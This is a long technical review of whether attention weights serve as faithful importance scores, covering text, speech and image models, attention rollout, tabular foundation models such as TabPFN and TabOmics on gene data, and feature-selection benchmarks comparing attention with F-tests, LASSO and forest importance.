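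With the largest constant, the average weight on these tokens rose by 16% to 24%. The researchers measured how much was lost as the distance to earlier text grew. GPT-2 and the smaller LLaMA model did not improve significantly. The larger LLaMA model got worse by up to 5 percentage points, though this result comes from only two random seeds. The OPT model gained up to 2.8 points at short distances and lost up to 1.5 at longer ones, so the net effect was about zero.

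The evidence is weaker than it looks because, in absolute terms, the weights rose only from about 0.011 to between 0.013 and 0.014. The researchers also checked the increase only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results are for distances of 40 to 90. Still, inserting commas at likely clause boundaries helped some of the models. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens matter because of the information in their vectors. In the three-token example, this would mean the values matter more than the weights.

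They also argue that a model's average attention to distant text does not predict how well it retrieves facts from that text. Their figures do not support this well. At a distance of 80 tokens, attention had faded most in GPT-2, less in the smaller LLaMA model and least in OPT. GPT-2 ranked the right name above three wrong ones in 10% of trials, the smaller LLaMA model in 58.5% and OPT in 84%, the order that fading attention would predict. The models also differ in size, so the comparison cannot show whether attention predicts retrieval.

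Two other studies from 2026 tested attention on speech and images. In *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, Won (2026) studied a detector of fake voices that uses six groups of acoustic measurements as queries and spreads their attention weights over 13 layers of a large speech network. Won removed one layer at a time from the attention calculation and recorded the rise in the error rate. For replayed recordings of a real voice, removing layers with larger weights tended to raise the error rate more, with a rank correlation of +0.62 (p = 0.03). For synthetic speech, the correlation was −0.28 (p = 0.35).

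The same mechanism in the same trained model was therefore faithful on one task, with no evidence that it was faithful on the other. The average weights barely changed when Won resampled the recordings, so stable attention weights are not necessarily faithful. Removing the whole branch of acoustic measurements raised the error rate for replayed recordings from 2.00% to 2.76% but lowered it for synthetic speech from 2.19% to 1.52%. This may account for the difference in faithfulness, because weights inside a branch reveal little about a classifier that would do better without that branch. Both correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 13 layers. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval is 0.1 to 0.9 for the first and −0.7 to 0.3 for the second.

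The result for images was clearer. Behrad, Tuytelaars and Wagemans (2026), in *Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs*, divide a photograph into seven regions and use attention between the regions to predict its type of composition, such as a single centred shape. A region's importance is the sum of the weights that other regions give it. When they deleted regions one by one from 9,600 test photographs, the model's confidence fell fastest if they started with the highest-attention regions, more slowly in a random order, and slowest if they started with the lowest. Deleting the highest-attention region first lowered confidence about five times as much as deleting a random one. With only the three highest-ranked regions, the F1 score was 73.8%, against 36.9% with the three lowest and 80.4% with all seven.

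Here the weights refer to a few separate regions, followed by a single attention stage. This design is closer to the models without an encoder in the 2019 studies than to a deep language model. When the researchers trained the same design to predict an overall composition score for paintings, the weights were nearly equal, so there was no ranking to test.

### Attention rollout and gradient-weighted attention

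Abnar and Zuidema proposed a repair for two of the problems, the stacked layers and the bypass. For each layer, attention rollout averages the weights over the heads to get a matrix W, and then mixes in the bypass:

A = ½·W + ½·I

The identity matrix I stands for each token's own information, which the bypass carries forward. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers, from the last back to the first, gives

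rollout = A_L · … · A₂ · A₁

Take two tokens and two layers. In the first layer, token 1 gives weights of 0.2 to itself and 0.8 to token 2, and token 2 gives 0.6 to token 1 and 0.4 to itself. In the second layer, token 1 gives 0.9 to itself and 0.1 to token 2. With the bypass, token 1's row becomes (0.6, 0.4) in the first layer and (0.95, 0.05) in the second, and token 2's row in the first layer is (0.3, 0.7). Token 1 therefore ends up with

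0.95·(0.6, 0.4) + 0.05·(0.3, 0.7) = (0.585, 0.415)

Token 2 has a weight of only 0.1 in the last layer, which suggests that it hardly matters. Rollout gives it 0.415 because the first layer had already mixed information from it into token 1.

In the singular-or-plural model, rollout raised the last layer's correlation with the word-replacement scores from 0.29 to 0.71, but on a sentiment classifier its correlation with gradients was only 0.13, compared with 0.09 for the raw weights. *AtMan* (2023) adapts rollout to a language model and compares it with a method that manipulates attention and records the effect on the output. On a question-answering data set, rollout had a mean average precision of 23.1, and the other method had 73.7. Abnar and Zuidema designed rollout for models in which every token can draw on the whole text. They warn that it favours early tokens in language models, where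 each token can draw only on those before it.

Rollout still uses the weights without the values. It also treats all heads as equally important, and it gives the same answer whichever class one asks about. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, meaning the amount by which the score for a class would change if that weight grew slightly, addresses all three problems. In the three-token example, the gradients with respect to the weights are simply the values 0.1, 1 and 5, so the products are 0.07, 0.2 and 0.5, exactly the contributions. *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (2023) gives a simple version for several layers, which replaces each layer's matrix with

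A′ = I + mean over heads of (A ⊙ G)

where G contains the gradients and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The layer matrices are then multiplied together as in rollout.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, use a more elaborate version that replaces the weight with a relevance score, calculated by passing the class score backwards through every layer while keeping the total constant. They keep only the positive products, which discards evidence against the class. They tested the method on an image classifier by masking 10% to 90% of the pixels in order of importance and averaging the remaining accuracy.

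| Method | Accuracy, most important pixels masked first (lower is better) | Accuracy, least important masked first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 24.0 | 45.6 |
| Rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 |
| Gradient-weighted relevance | 17.0 | 54.2 |

Rollout accounts for much of the gain over raw attention, and the gradient-weighted method adds a smaller gain. When the researchers replaced the gradient in their formula with the attention weight itself, the figures were 18.2 and 52.9. Masked images are unlike those in the training data, so part of the fall in accuracy may come from extrapolation.

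Chefer and her co-authors fine-tuned BERT on film reviews and compared each method's top 10 to 80 tokens with passages that people had marked as the reasons for the rating. Their own method matched these passages best for every number of tokens tested. This comparison measures how plausible the highlighted words are to people. If the model relied on words that people had not marked, a method that correctly identified those words would score badly.

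*Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) compares weighting attention by the full gradient with weighting it by the gradient's absolute value. Using the absolute value aims to remove the influence of the final classifier and show only how the attention layers behave. But it also means a word that counts against the predicted class can score as high as one that counts for it.

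## Attention weights in models of tables and gene data

Attention weights are easier to turn into importance scores for tables than for texts. Each column of a table holds the same measurement in every row, so an analyst can average its weights over the rows to get one score for the column. In texts, the third word of one film review has no counterpart in the next, so the weights can't be averaged in this way. Attention weights are attractive for gene data, where a table may have 20,000 columns, because a single run of the model produces weights for all of them, while permutation importance needs at least one more run per column.

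### How a transformer reads a table

FT-Transformer, a network that Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data*, adapted from text models, turns every cell of a row into a token. For a numerical column j with the value xⱼ, the token is

Tⱼ = bⱼ + xⱼ·Wⱼ

where bⱼ and Wⱼ are vectors that the network learns for that column. For a categorical column, the network looks up a learned vector for each category instead. As in many text classifiers, the prediction comes from the final vector of an added classification token.

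A row of the five-column example becomes six tokens, one for each of X1 to X5 plus a classification token. In every layer and head, the classification token has six attention weights, one for each token including itself. Averaging each of the other five weights over layers, heads and rows gives a score for each column.

Unlike correlation or LASSO, attention has no exact answer for the five-column example. The experiments on text classifiers showed that two networks can make the same predictions with very different attention weights. Researchers therefore compare attention scores with other rankings or test them on artificial tables in which they know the relevant columns.

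### Attention rankings from 2020 and 2021

Škrlj, Džeroski and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Importance Estimation with Self-Attention Networks*, used a simpler design without a token per column. A softmax layer computes one weight per column from the row's values, the network multiplies each value by its weight, and two ordinary layers make the prediction. The researchers tried three scores:

- the average weight over all rows
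- the average weight over the rows that the network classified correctly
- a softmax of the diagonal of the layer's weight matrix, which needs no rows at all

The scores were compared with mutual information, a random forest ranking and ReliefF, which rates a column by how well it separates each row from its nearest neighbours in other classes. The two averages were most similar to each other and to ReliefF, and the diagonal score was most similar to the random forest ranking.

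Because methods can agree and still be wrong, the researchers also trained a logistic regression on the top columns of each ranking. On a table of 7,070 genes from 77 lymphoma patients, the columns chosen by attention outperformed those of every other method by more than 15%. ReliefF did best on speech recordings and on madelon, an artificial table for testing feature selection. Škrlj and colleagues attribute the weaker results of attention to small data sets, but the lymphoma table, where attention did best, has the fewest rows. A small attention weight in this network also does not necessarily mean that a column is unimportant, because a later layer can multiply that column by a large coefficient.

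Gorishniy and colleagues averaged the classification token's attention weights in FT-Transformer and compared the resulting feature ranking with one from a permutation test. The attention ranking agreed with the permutation ranking about as well as one from integrated gradients did, a slower method that adds up gradients between a baseline input and the actual row. This is evidence that attention weights reflect how much the model relies on each feature. It is weaker evidence of how much each feature matters in the data, because permutation importance can overrate features that nearly duplicate others.

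*The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning* (Dubbeldam, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) tested the whole attention map, including the weights between features, on generated tables with a known network of links. Two columns were linked if they still depended on each other once all the other columns were known. FT-Transformer and similar models, trained to predict one column from the rest, recovered these links little better than guessing. Restricting the models to the true links improved their predictions.

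Such a model is trained only to predict the target, not to match its weights to the true links. However, most possible links in a table are between two features rather than between a feature and the target, so the result does not show whether the target's own weights rank the features well.

### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a network trained once on a very large number of tables and then applied to new tables without further training. The user supplies the labelled rows and the new rows together, and the model predicts the missing labels in one run. Because its parameters do not change, whatever it infers about the new table exists only in the tokens' vectors during that run. The best-known family, TabPFN, learns from artificial tables. A generator draws a random graph of causes and effects, computes each node from its parents with a random function, and uses some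 nodes as features and one as the label. After millions of such tables, the model has learned a general procedure for working out from labelled rows which columns predict the label.

Gene data were a problem for these models at first, because the 2025 version of TabPFN was meant for at most 500 columns. In *TabPFN-Wide*, Kolberg, Kreuer and colleagues (2025) continued its training on artificial tables widened to as many as 8,000 columns. The extra columns were noisy mixtures of the original ones, meant to imitate the correlations between genes.

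López-García, Bote-Curiel and colleagues (2026), in *TabOmics*, trained a small model from scratch with a similar method. It has 7.3 million parameters, about a thirtieth as many as TabPFN-3.5, and took about 2.5 days to train on one graphics processor. They tested it on 46 classification tasks, most of them about cancer subtypes. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a patient who belongs to a class gets a higher predicted probability for it than one who does not. TabOmics had an average AUC of 0.943 when the researchers averaged eight runs, compared with 0.942 for TabPFN-3.5, 0.915 for XGBoost and 0.914 for a random forest. One task uses the leukaemia table that Golub and his co-authors made famous, now with all 72 patients. TabOmics reached 0.998 on it, and a random forest 0.995.

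### The score in TabOmics

TabOmics represents the whole table as a grid with one token per cell, plus a column of label tokens. Each of its 12 layers does three things:

1. Within each row, every token draws on all the tokens of that row, including the label token.
2. Within each column, every token draws on the tokens of the labelled rows.
3. A small network processes each token separately.

The label token of a new row starts with a placeholder, and its final vector gives the prediction. The importance score uses only the attention within rows. For feature j it is

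sⱼ = (1 / LHM) · Σ over layers l · Σ over heads h · Σ over new rows r · a(r, j, l, h)

where a(r, j, l, h) is the weight that feature j receives from row r's label token in layer l and head h. L is the number of layers, H the number of heads per layer and M the number of new rows.

Suppose a model has two layers with one head each, and there are two new rows and three features.

| New row | Layer | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Weight on the label token itself |
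|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Average | | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.1 | 0.45 |

The scores are 0.225 each for A and B and 0.1 for C. They add up to 0.55 rather than 1 because the formula leaves out the label token's weight on itself. A and B have the same score even though the second layer concentrates on A in one row and on B in the other, so the average cannot show that different patients' predictions may depend on different genes.

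The formula ignores the values that the weights multiply, treats all heads and layers as equally important, and misses information that reaches the label token indirectly. For example, if information from gene A moves into gene B's token in one layer and the label token draws on B in the next, the formula counts that information toward B's importance. Attention rollout and gradient weighting try to fix these problems in text models.

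The main advantage of attention scores is speed. TabOmics took about eight seconds per run on a typical task in one of the cancer benchmarks. At that rate, shuffling each of 20,531 genes once would take about two days, while the attention scores need only one run.

Kolberg and colleagues average the weights over both the labelled and the new rows. López-García and colleagues prefer the new rows because the label tokens there turn into predictions, while those in the labelled rows contain known answers. In their tests on artificial tables, the choice changed the results by at most 0.002.

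### TabPFN-Wide: planted columns and a literature check

Kolberg and colleagues first tested their scores on artificial tables with 50 rows and 200 to 5,000 columns, of which 3, 5 or 7 carried information about the label and the rest were noise. They counted how many of the k informative columns were among the k columns with the highest scores. Attention did about as well as impurity importance from a random forest of 200 trees.

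They then looked at gene activity in four cancers, took the ten genes with the highest attention scores in each, and searched the medical literature for them.

| Cancer | Direct link to this cancer | Link to cancer in general | No known link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Ovarian | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Sarcoma | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Low-grade glioma | 1 | 5 | 4 |

This is weak evidence that the scores are right. The researchers did not look up ten random genes for comparison, and the literature on genes and cancer is so large that many random genes would have some link. The criteria were also loose. One of the sarcoma genes codes for a bitter taste receptor, and its general link to cancer comes from a study of head and neck tumours. The study cited for the ovarian gene MT1F is about a different gene, MTA1. Kolberg and colleagues advise caution about applying the scores to real biomedical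 data and leave a systematic evaluation to future work.

### TabOmics: planted columns in wider tables

López-García and colleagues used measurable tests instead of a literature search and compared attention with other rankings throughout. They began with the same kind of artificial table, but used up to 30,000 columns and added 200 new rows to the 50 labelled ones. They made 15 tables for each width. As in the forest simulations, they measured recovery by the AUC for columns, which is how often an informative column outscores a noise column.

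TabOmics's recovery stayed between 0.826 and 0.859 at every table width. TabPFN-Wide scored higher on the narrowest tables, 0.884 against 0.828, but the difference was not significant, and the two models were nearly equal from 2,000 columns onward. Recovery with random forest impurity importance fell from 0.728 to 0.532 as the tables grew wider.

The forest's decline is probably due partly to its size. A tree grown on 50 rows can have at most 49 splits. If the forest had 100 trees, the default in scikit-learn, it could use at most 4,900 columns, so at least 25,100 of the 30,000 would have a score of zero. The researchers counted a tie as half a success, which pulls the AUC toward 0.5 whenever the forest misses an informative column. More trees would break many of these ties. Kolberg and her co-authors used 200 trees, narrower tables and a different measure, which may partly explain why they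 found no advantage for attention.

In a table with 30,000 columns, a recovery of 0.859 would still mean that, on average, about 4,200 noise columns score higher than an informative one. Some informative columns may rank near the top, but a list of the top ten could easily miss several others.

With 30,000 columns, TabPFN-Wide's attention still ranked the informative columns about as well as TabOmics's did, but its predictions had an AUC of 0.484, no better than guessing. TabOmics's predictions stayed above chance in the widest tables, with AUCs between 0.636 and 0.652. Attention can therefore identify the relevant columns even when the model predicts poorly, so a high recovery score is evidence about the data but does not establish that the attention weights are faithful to the model's predictions.

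### TabOmics: gene rankings in eight cancer tasks

The remaining tests used eight tables of gene activity, each with 12,042 to 20,531 genes, to predict the subtype of a cancer. The researchers divided the patients into five groups. They ranked the genes using four groups, trained a logistic regression on the top genes, and tested it on the fifth. Because they used the same type of classifier for every ranking, differences in accuracy came from the choice of genes.

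They also checked how much the rankings changed from one set of patients to another. The Jaccard index of two lists is the number of genes on both divided by the number on at least one.

The breast cancer data allowed a partial check of the ranking, because the subtype labels come from the activity of 50 genes, known as PAM50. A good ranking should place many of those genes near the top. A random list of ten genes would contain about 0.03 of them on average.

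| Ranking | AUC with top 10 genes | AUC with top 50 | AUC with top 500 | Jaccard index of the top 100 | PAM50 genes in top 10, first breast table | PAM50 genes in top 10, second breast table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabOmics attention | 0.926 | 0.955 | 0.962 | 0.34 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| TabPFN-Wide attention | 0.929 | 0.956 | 0.965 | 0.38 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Random forest impurity | 0.920 | 0.949 | 0.959 | 0.14 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
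| F statistic | 0.897 | 0.927 | 0.961 | 0.61 | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| Random genes | 0.782 | 0.884 | 0.945 | – | – | – |

The logistic regression had an AUC of 0.953 with all genes, and fifty genes chosen by attention were enough to match it. The differences between TabOmics, TabPFN-Wide and the random forest were not significant for any number of genes, but TabOmics beat the F statistic on all eight tasks with 50 and with 100 genes. This is probably because the F statistic scores each gene separately, so its top ten genes can all carry the same information.

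This test is not very sensitive, because 500 random genes already reach 0.945. Information about the subtype is spread over thousands of genes, much as in the leukaemia table, where predictors with 10 to 200 genes all worked. Many different lists can predict well, so good predictions do not show that a list is the right one.

The stability figures confirm this. A Jaccard index of 0.34 means that two lists of 100 genes share about 51, even though the two groups used to make them share three quarters of their patients. The forest's lists share about 25 genes, and the F statistic's about 76. The F statistic gives the most stable list but the worst predictions from ten genes, so stability alone is a poor reason to prefer a ranking.

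The strongest result for attention is on the PAM50 labels. In both breast cancer tables, nearly half of the top ten genes by attention weight are among the 50 that define the labels, and the forest found fewer than half as many. The F statistic did well on one table and failed almost completely on the other. López-García and colleagues describe the PAM50 result as a positive control. It shows that the scores can find genes that define the label, but those genes were already known.

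Even here, the ranking mixes PAM50 genes with others. In the first breast cancer table, two genes, FOXC1 and GABRP, were in the top ten in all five rounds, but only FOXC1 belongs to PAM50. A gene outside PAM50 can score high because its activity rises and falls with that of the PAM50 genes. The test counts such a gene as a miss but doesn't show whether the model depends on it.

### Near copies and interactions

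The artificial tables in both studies had no redundant columns, so they cannot show how attention treats a near copy such as X2. This matters a great deal in gene data, because genes that work together have correlated activity.

Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, tested TabPFN on tables with 1,500 labelled rows, a two-class target and two informative columns. When they added only random columns, up to a total of 512, the two informative columns always received the most attention. They then kept the total at 512 and replaced between 1 and 128 of the random columns with nonlinear transformations of the informative ones. The predictions stayed as good as before, but the transformed columns drew attention away from the originals, and in some tables one of the originals was no longer among the two columns with the most attention.

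They also computed SHAP values, which use Shapley's method to divide each prediction among the columns. With eight transformed columns in the table, SHAP also ranked one of the two original columns below the top two. The attention scores may therefore have described the model accurately, since it used the transformed columns as substitutes. An analyst who assumed the top two columns were the ones in the rule would still have been wrong, as with the five-column model that splits its weight between X1 and X2.

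It is also unknown whether the attention scores would find columns like X3 and X4, which matter only together, because López-García and colleagues did not test the scores on madelon, a table whose label depends on interactions between a few columns. All versions of TabOmics did worse on madelon than the other foundation models, with AUCs of 0.886 to 0.898 against 0.939 to 0.970, but better than the random forest, which had an AUC of 0.755.

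### Changing the attention inside TabPFN

A direct way to test whether attention affects a prediction is to change the attention and rerun the model. Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Alignment with Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models*, did this with the second version of TabPFN on 128 artificial tables with ten columns, only one of which affected the target. They reduced by 10% everything that a column's token passes to the other tokens in one layer, and measured how much the prediction's dependence on each column changed. This version of TabPFN puts two columns into each token, so they changed columns in pairs.

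Weakening the pair with the relevant column mainly changed the model's coefficients for that pair. The effect was strongest in the last layer, where a change in the new rows had about nine times the effect of the same change in the labelled rows. This supports López-García and her co-authors' decision to score only the new rows. It also casts doubt on averaging over all 12 layers, because averaging counts the early layers, where a column's messages had less effect on its own coefficient, as much as the last. Hu and Ghelichi saw a related pattern in the attention weights, which were mostly on the label token in an early layer and on the informative columns in the last.

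Zhao and colleagues scaled the product of attention weight and value, so their experiment shows that TabPFN uses these routes, but not that the size of a weight measures how much the model uses them. They do not treat concentrated attention as evidence of how the model works.

Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) give a reason for this caution in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*. They removed the attention heads of TabPFN-2.5 one at a time and measured the change in its predictions. The model has 18 layers with three heads each when it predicts numbers. One of their two artificial targets was a·b + c, an interaction plus a separate term, which is the same form as the rule in the five-column example.

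Two heads in the first layer had equally concentrated attention, each with an entropy of 0.22 on a scale where 1 means equal weights for all tokens. Removing one of them changed the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times as much as removing any other head in any layer. Removing the other had almost no effect. The TabOmics formula would give both heads the same influence on the score.

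On the second target, the square of the sum of 50 columns, the same head had the largest effect, but in the seventeenth layer instead of the first. A fixed rule for weighting heads and layers by importance would therefore not work for every table. Gupta and colleagues warn that two artificial data sets are too few to generalise from. Removing one head at a time can also understate a head's role if another head does the same job, as Kadem and Zheng point out for text models.

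TabPFN-2.5 also combines several columns in one token, so its attention weights cannot give each column its own score. Kolberg and her co-authors had to switch off this grouping to compute scores for single genes.

With gene data, an analyst can use attention scores to cut 20,000 genes to a list of 100, then test those genes directly by shuffling each one once in the new rows. At eight seconds per run, the test would take TabOmics about 14 minutes. The analyst would have to shuffle a gene and its near copies together.

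## The measures compared in feature-selection benchmarks

The gene-ranking test of attention, which trained a logistic regression on the top genes of each ranking, is a small version of a feature-selection contest. Larger contests work in the same way:

1. Compute each importance score on the training rows and rank the columns by it.
2. Keep the top k columns of each ranking and drop the rest.
3. Train a new model, called the downstream model, on the remaining columns.
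4. Compare the downstream models' accuracy on test rows, and repeat for other data sets and values of k.

In the five-column example with k = 3 and unlimited data, correlation ranks X1 and X2 first, then picks the third feature at random from X3, X4 and X5, which all score zero. The downstream model never gets both coins, so its mean squared error can't fall below 3. Impurity importance in totally randomised trees ranks X1, X3 and X4 first, which allows an error of 2.

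A contest shows how useful a ranking is for prediction, but not whether the scores are faithful to the model they came from. If an analyst computes permutation importance for a plain linear regression on the five columns, X1 gets a high score and the other four get zero, which describes the regression correctly. But the analyst must then choose two more columns from the four tied ones, and only one of the six possible pairs is X3 and X4. The faithful score would therefore usually lose to the forest's score.

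The contest also hardly penalises near copies, since a list with X2 in place of X1 still allows an error of 2.19. The result depends on the downstream model too. A linear model can't use the interaction, so every list that includes X1 would give an error of 3.

### Random, corrupted and product columns in 2023

In 2023, Cherepanova and colleagues ran a contest on 12 data sets with up to 150 columns, all numerical. In their main setting they doubled the number of columns in each table, then let every method keep as many columns as the table originally had. They tried three kinds of extra column:

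- random columns, drawn from a normal distribution
- corrupted columns, each equal to half a real column plus half as much noise with the same standard deviation
- product columns, each the product of two real columns picked at random

The benchmark tuned each selection method together with its downstream model, using 100 trials per combination, and then trained the final model from ten random starting points. On each data set it ranked the methods by test performance, giving rank 1 to every method not significantly different from the best. The table shows the average ranks when the downstream model was a plain neural network. The ranking covered ten entries, including "no selection", which kept every column. The table leaves out three of the ten, LassoNet and two other LASSO variants for neural networks.

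| Method | Random columns | Corrupted columns | Product columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-test | 2.66 | 7.33 | 6.58 |
| LASSO | 5.91 | 5.42 | 5.33 |
| Random forest impurity | 2.91 | 4.67 | 3.25 |
| XGBoost average gain | 2.33 | 2.67 | 3.83 |
| Attention maps | 3.83 | 3.58 | 3.50 |
| Deep Lasso | 2.33 | 2.58 | 2.67 |
| No selection | 8.08 | 8.00 | 4.50 |

The F-test screens out random columns well because their correlations with the target are tiny in large tables. In the California house-price data, which has 20,640 rows, a random column typically has a correlation of about 0.007, and the F-test kept only real columns.

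The F-test has much more trouble with corrupted columns. A corrupted column has a correlation of 0.71 with its original. If the original has a correlation of 0.5 with the target, the corrupted column has about 0.35, so it outranks every real column with a weaker correlation. The F-test keeps it along with the original, just as correlation ranks X2 next to X1. When three quarters of the columns in the house-price table were corrupted, the neural network's root mean squared error was 0.569 with the columns the F-test chose, 0.516 with all the columns and 0.454 with the columns LASSO chose.

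LASSO's rank hardly changes between the three settings. It gives a corrupted column little or no weight when the original is in the model, but it captures only linear relationships. The benchmark also requires exactly k columns, and LASSO gives no natural order for columns whose coefficients are zero.

With corrupted columns, the random forest falls in rank from 2.91 to 4.67, and XGBoost only from 2.33 to 2.67. One likely reason is that the forest uses random subsets of columns, so a corrupted column gets credit whenever its original is missing from the subset. XGBoost drew at least half of the columns for each tree, so the original was available more often. The test was also easier for both methods than many real tables would be. It had no categorical columns, so the bias toward columns with many values could do less harm, and the forest's trees were at most ten levels deep.

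Product columns can be useful because they give a model interactions it would otherwise have to learn. This is why "no selection" rose to 4.50, ahead of both the F-test and LASSO. The F-test is at a disadvantage because several products can share one strong column and crowd out everything else. In the forest-cover data, where products made up three quarters of the table, the neural network's accuracy was 48.8% with the columns the F-test selected and 96.9% with all columns.

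On one table of object images with 1,000 classes, the columns XGBoost selected gave an accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 96.0% for all columns. Training XGBoost on this table took so long that the researchers used default settings instead of tuning it, which may explain the lower accuracy.

Attention maps kept an average rank between 3.50 and 3.83. Their scores come from FT-Transformer, which processes all the columns together, so it can learn that a corrupted column adds little information beyond the original. However, a method's average rank also depends on how the others perform. When the F-test falls several places, other methods move up without selecting better features.

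Attention was also mediocre at the easiest task. When random columns were added, an average of 81% of the columns it kept were real, compared with 92% for the F-test and 82% for LASSO. Random selection would give 50%. A softmax never gives a column a weight of exactly zero, so even random columns get some attention.

Attention scores gained no clear advantage when the downstream model was itself an FT-Transformer. Their average rank was 3.75 with random columns, where the random forest ranked best at 1.75; 3.42 with corrupted columns, where XGBoost ranked best at 2.42; and 3.83 with products, where Deep Lasso ranked best at 2.41.

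Deep Lasso, the researchers' own method, had the best or joint best rank in all three settings with the plain neural network, but it takes much more computation than a tree-based score. It also failed badly on one table, which records the phases of hand gestures. After the researchers added random columns, only 49% of the columns that Deep Lasso kept were real, about what chance would give, compared with 98% for the forest. The neural network's accuracy was 59.4% with the forest's columns, 48.5% with Deep Lasso's, 46.6% with all columns and 45.8% with LASSO's, of which only 40% were real.

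The rankings agreed most when the extra columns were random and least when they were products. In the product setting, the forest and XGBoost gave similar rankings, and the forest's ranking also resembled the F-test's. Deep Lasso was closest to the other LASSO methods and to attention maps. These comparisons used Spearman correlation over all the columns, which can understate agreement because two methods may keep the same columns but order them differently, and the order makes no difference to the downstream model.

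### Accuracy and running time in SelectArena

The much larger *SelectArena*, published in October 2026, compares 15 methods, including random selection, on 71 real data sets chosen from 368 candidates. The methods include the F-test, mutual information, gain ratio, mRMR, LASSO, the elastic net, forest impurity, a single decision tree and leave-one-out importance. They do not include permutation importance, attention or Deep Lasso.

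The five downstream models are a linear model, a random forest, LightGBM, a neural network (RealMLP) and a tabular foundation model (TabICLv2). Each method selects k columns, for five values of k. In tables with up to 100 columns, k ranges from one sixth to five sixths of the columns. In wider tables the values grow exponentially, so from 7,000 genes a method would keep between 5 and about 1,600. Each method has an hour to select columns, and if it runs out of time, random columns fill the remaining places.

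Forest impurity, the single tree, mutual information and the F-test had the four largest average improvements over a random choice. All but mutual information were also among the six fastest methods. The accuracy test in *SelectArena* uses only the columns that came with each data set, so no artificial corrupted copies crowd out useful columns. This may explain why the F-test did better than expected from the 2023 results. Its success also suggests that pure interactions like that of X3 and X4, which the F-test always misses, are not common enough in these tables to outweigh its strengths.

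The choice of columns mattered more than the choice of downstream model. For any one selection method, the improvement over random columns varied by at most 5.4 percentage points between downstream models. With TabICLv2 as the downstream model, it varied by 15.8 points between selection methods. Matching the selection method to the downstream model also helped little. LASSO did best with the linear model, but only by about half a point, and the columns the forest selected were most useful to TabICLv2, not to another forest.

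Leave-one-out importance was among the slowest methods and predicted poorly. The benchmark's leukaemia gene table is an extreme example. With five genes and two of the downstream models, the F-test, gain ratio, mutual information and forest impurity all gave an AUC of at least 0.98. Leave-one-out importance gave 0.65 and 0.74, about the same as the 0.71 and 0.73 from random genes.

The time limit is probably part of the reason, since an hour is short for retraining on thousands of genes. The score is also a poor fit for the task, because useful genes with overlapping information can all score near zero and miss the top k.

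### Stability under resampling

A ranking that changes completely when a few rows change is hard to interpret, even if every version predicts well. *SelectArena* measures stability by drawing 25 bootstrap samples from the same table, selecting columns on each, and comparing the lists. If every list has k of the p columns, its measure amounts to averaging the following over all pairs of lists:

stability = (columns in both lists − k²/p) / (k − k²/p)

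The term k²/p is the number of columns that two random lists of k columns, drawn from p, would share on average, so random lists score about 0 and identical lists score 1. For example, two lists of 10 columns out of 100 would share 1 column on average by chance. If they share 7, their stability is (7 − 1)/(10 − 1) = 0.67. Scores below 0.40 count as poor and scores above 0.75 as excellent.

Most methods were stable on tables with many rows per column and unstable on tables with few. The F-test and the methods based on distances between rows were the most stable, followed by the information-based methods. Forest impurity and the single tree predicted better than the F-test but were less stable. Leave-one-out importance and the step-by-step search methods were only slightly more stable than a random choice, partly because random columns often filled their lists.

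The F-test has an advantage here because it scores each feature separately. X1 and X2 are near copies, and both correlate highly with the target in almost any sample, so both stay near the top. But LASSO and single trees may use X1 in one sample and X2 in the next.

The Laplacian score, one of the distance-based methods, was among the most stable, but the columns it selected predicted worse than random ones. It ranks columns by how similar their values are in neighbouring rows, without using the target, so it can select the same columns in every sample even if they are unrelated to the target.

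### Rejection of noise columns

To test whether the methods reject irrelevant columns, *SelectArena* added columns of normally distributed random numbers to each table, increasing the number of columns by 50%, 75% or 100%, and measured the share of selected columns that were original. With 50% added, a random choice would score about 67%, because two thirds of the columns are original.

The F-test and the information-based methods did best, followed by the distance-based ones. Only the F-test and mutual information combined strong predictions with high scores for stability and noise rejection. The researchers therefore recommend the F-test when interpretation matters most, and forest impurity or a single tree when accuracy matters most.

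This test covers only the easiest kind of irrelevant column, random numbers that are independent of the target and of every other column. The F-test did well on such columns in 2023 but failed on the harder, corrupted columns used by Cherepanova and her co-authors. *SelectArena* acknowledges that its noise is simpler than what methods face in practice.

The test also counts every original column as a correct choice, even if it is unrelated to the target or repeats another column. This penalises methods that avoid redundancy. Markov blanket selection, for example, starts with the full table and deletes columns whose information the others already supply. It kept fewer original columns than a random choice would, because real columns often overlap and columns of random numbers do not. A method can therefore score low because it removed redundant columns as intended.

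### Permutation importance in a 2026 contest

In July 2026, Milletich and colleagues published a benchmark to test their fast conditional inference forest, which ranks features by the gains of its splits. The benchmark includes ordinary and conditional permutation importance, but not attention. It covers 22 classification and 8 regression data sets, with k between 5 and 100. The downstream models are nearest neighbours, support vector machines and a linear model (logistic or ridge regression).

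| Method | Average rank, classification | Place out of 17 | Average rank, regression | Place out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM's built-in score | 5.17 | 1 | 8.76 | 7 |
| Conditional inference forest, gain | 6.08 | 4 | 7.07 | 3 |
| Random forest impurity | 6.27 | 5 | 8.09 | 4 |
| Correlation, one column at a time | 10.65 | 12 | 9.35 | 10 |
| Permutation importance | 10.76 | 13 | 10.19 | 14 |
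| Conditional permutation importance | 13.13 | 17 | 13.61 | 18 |

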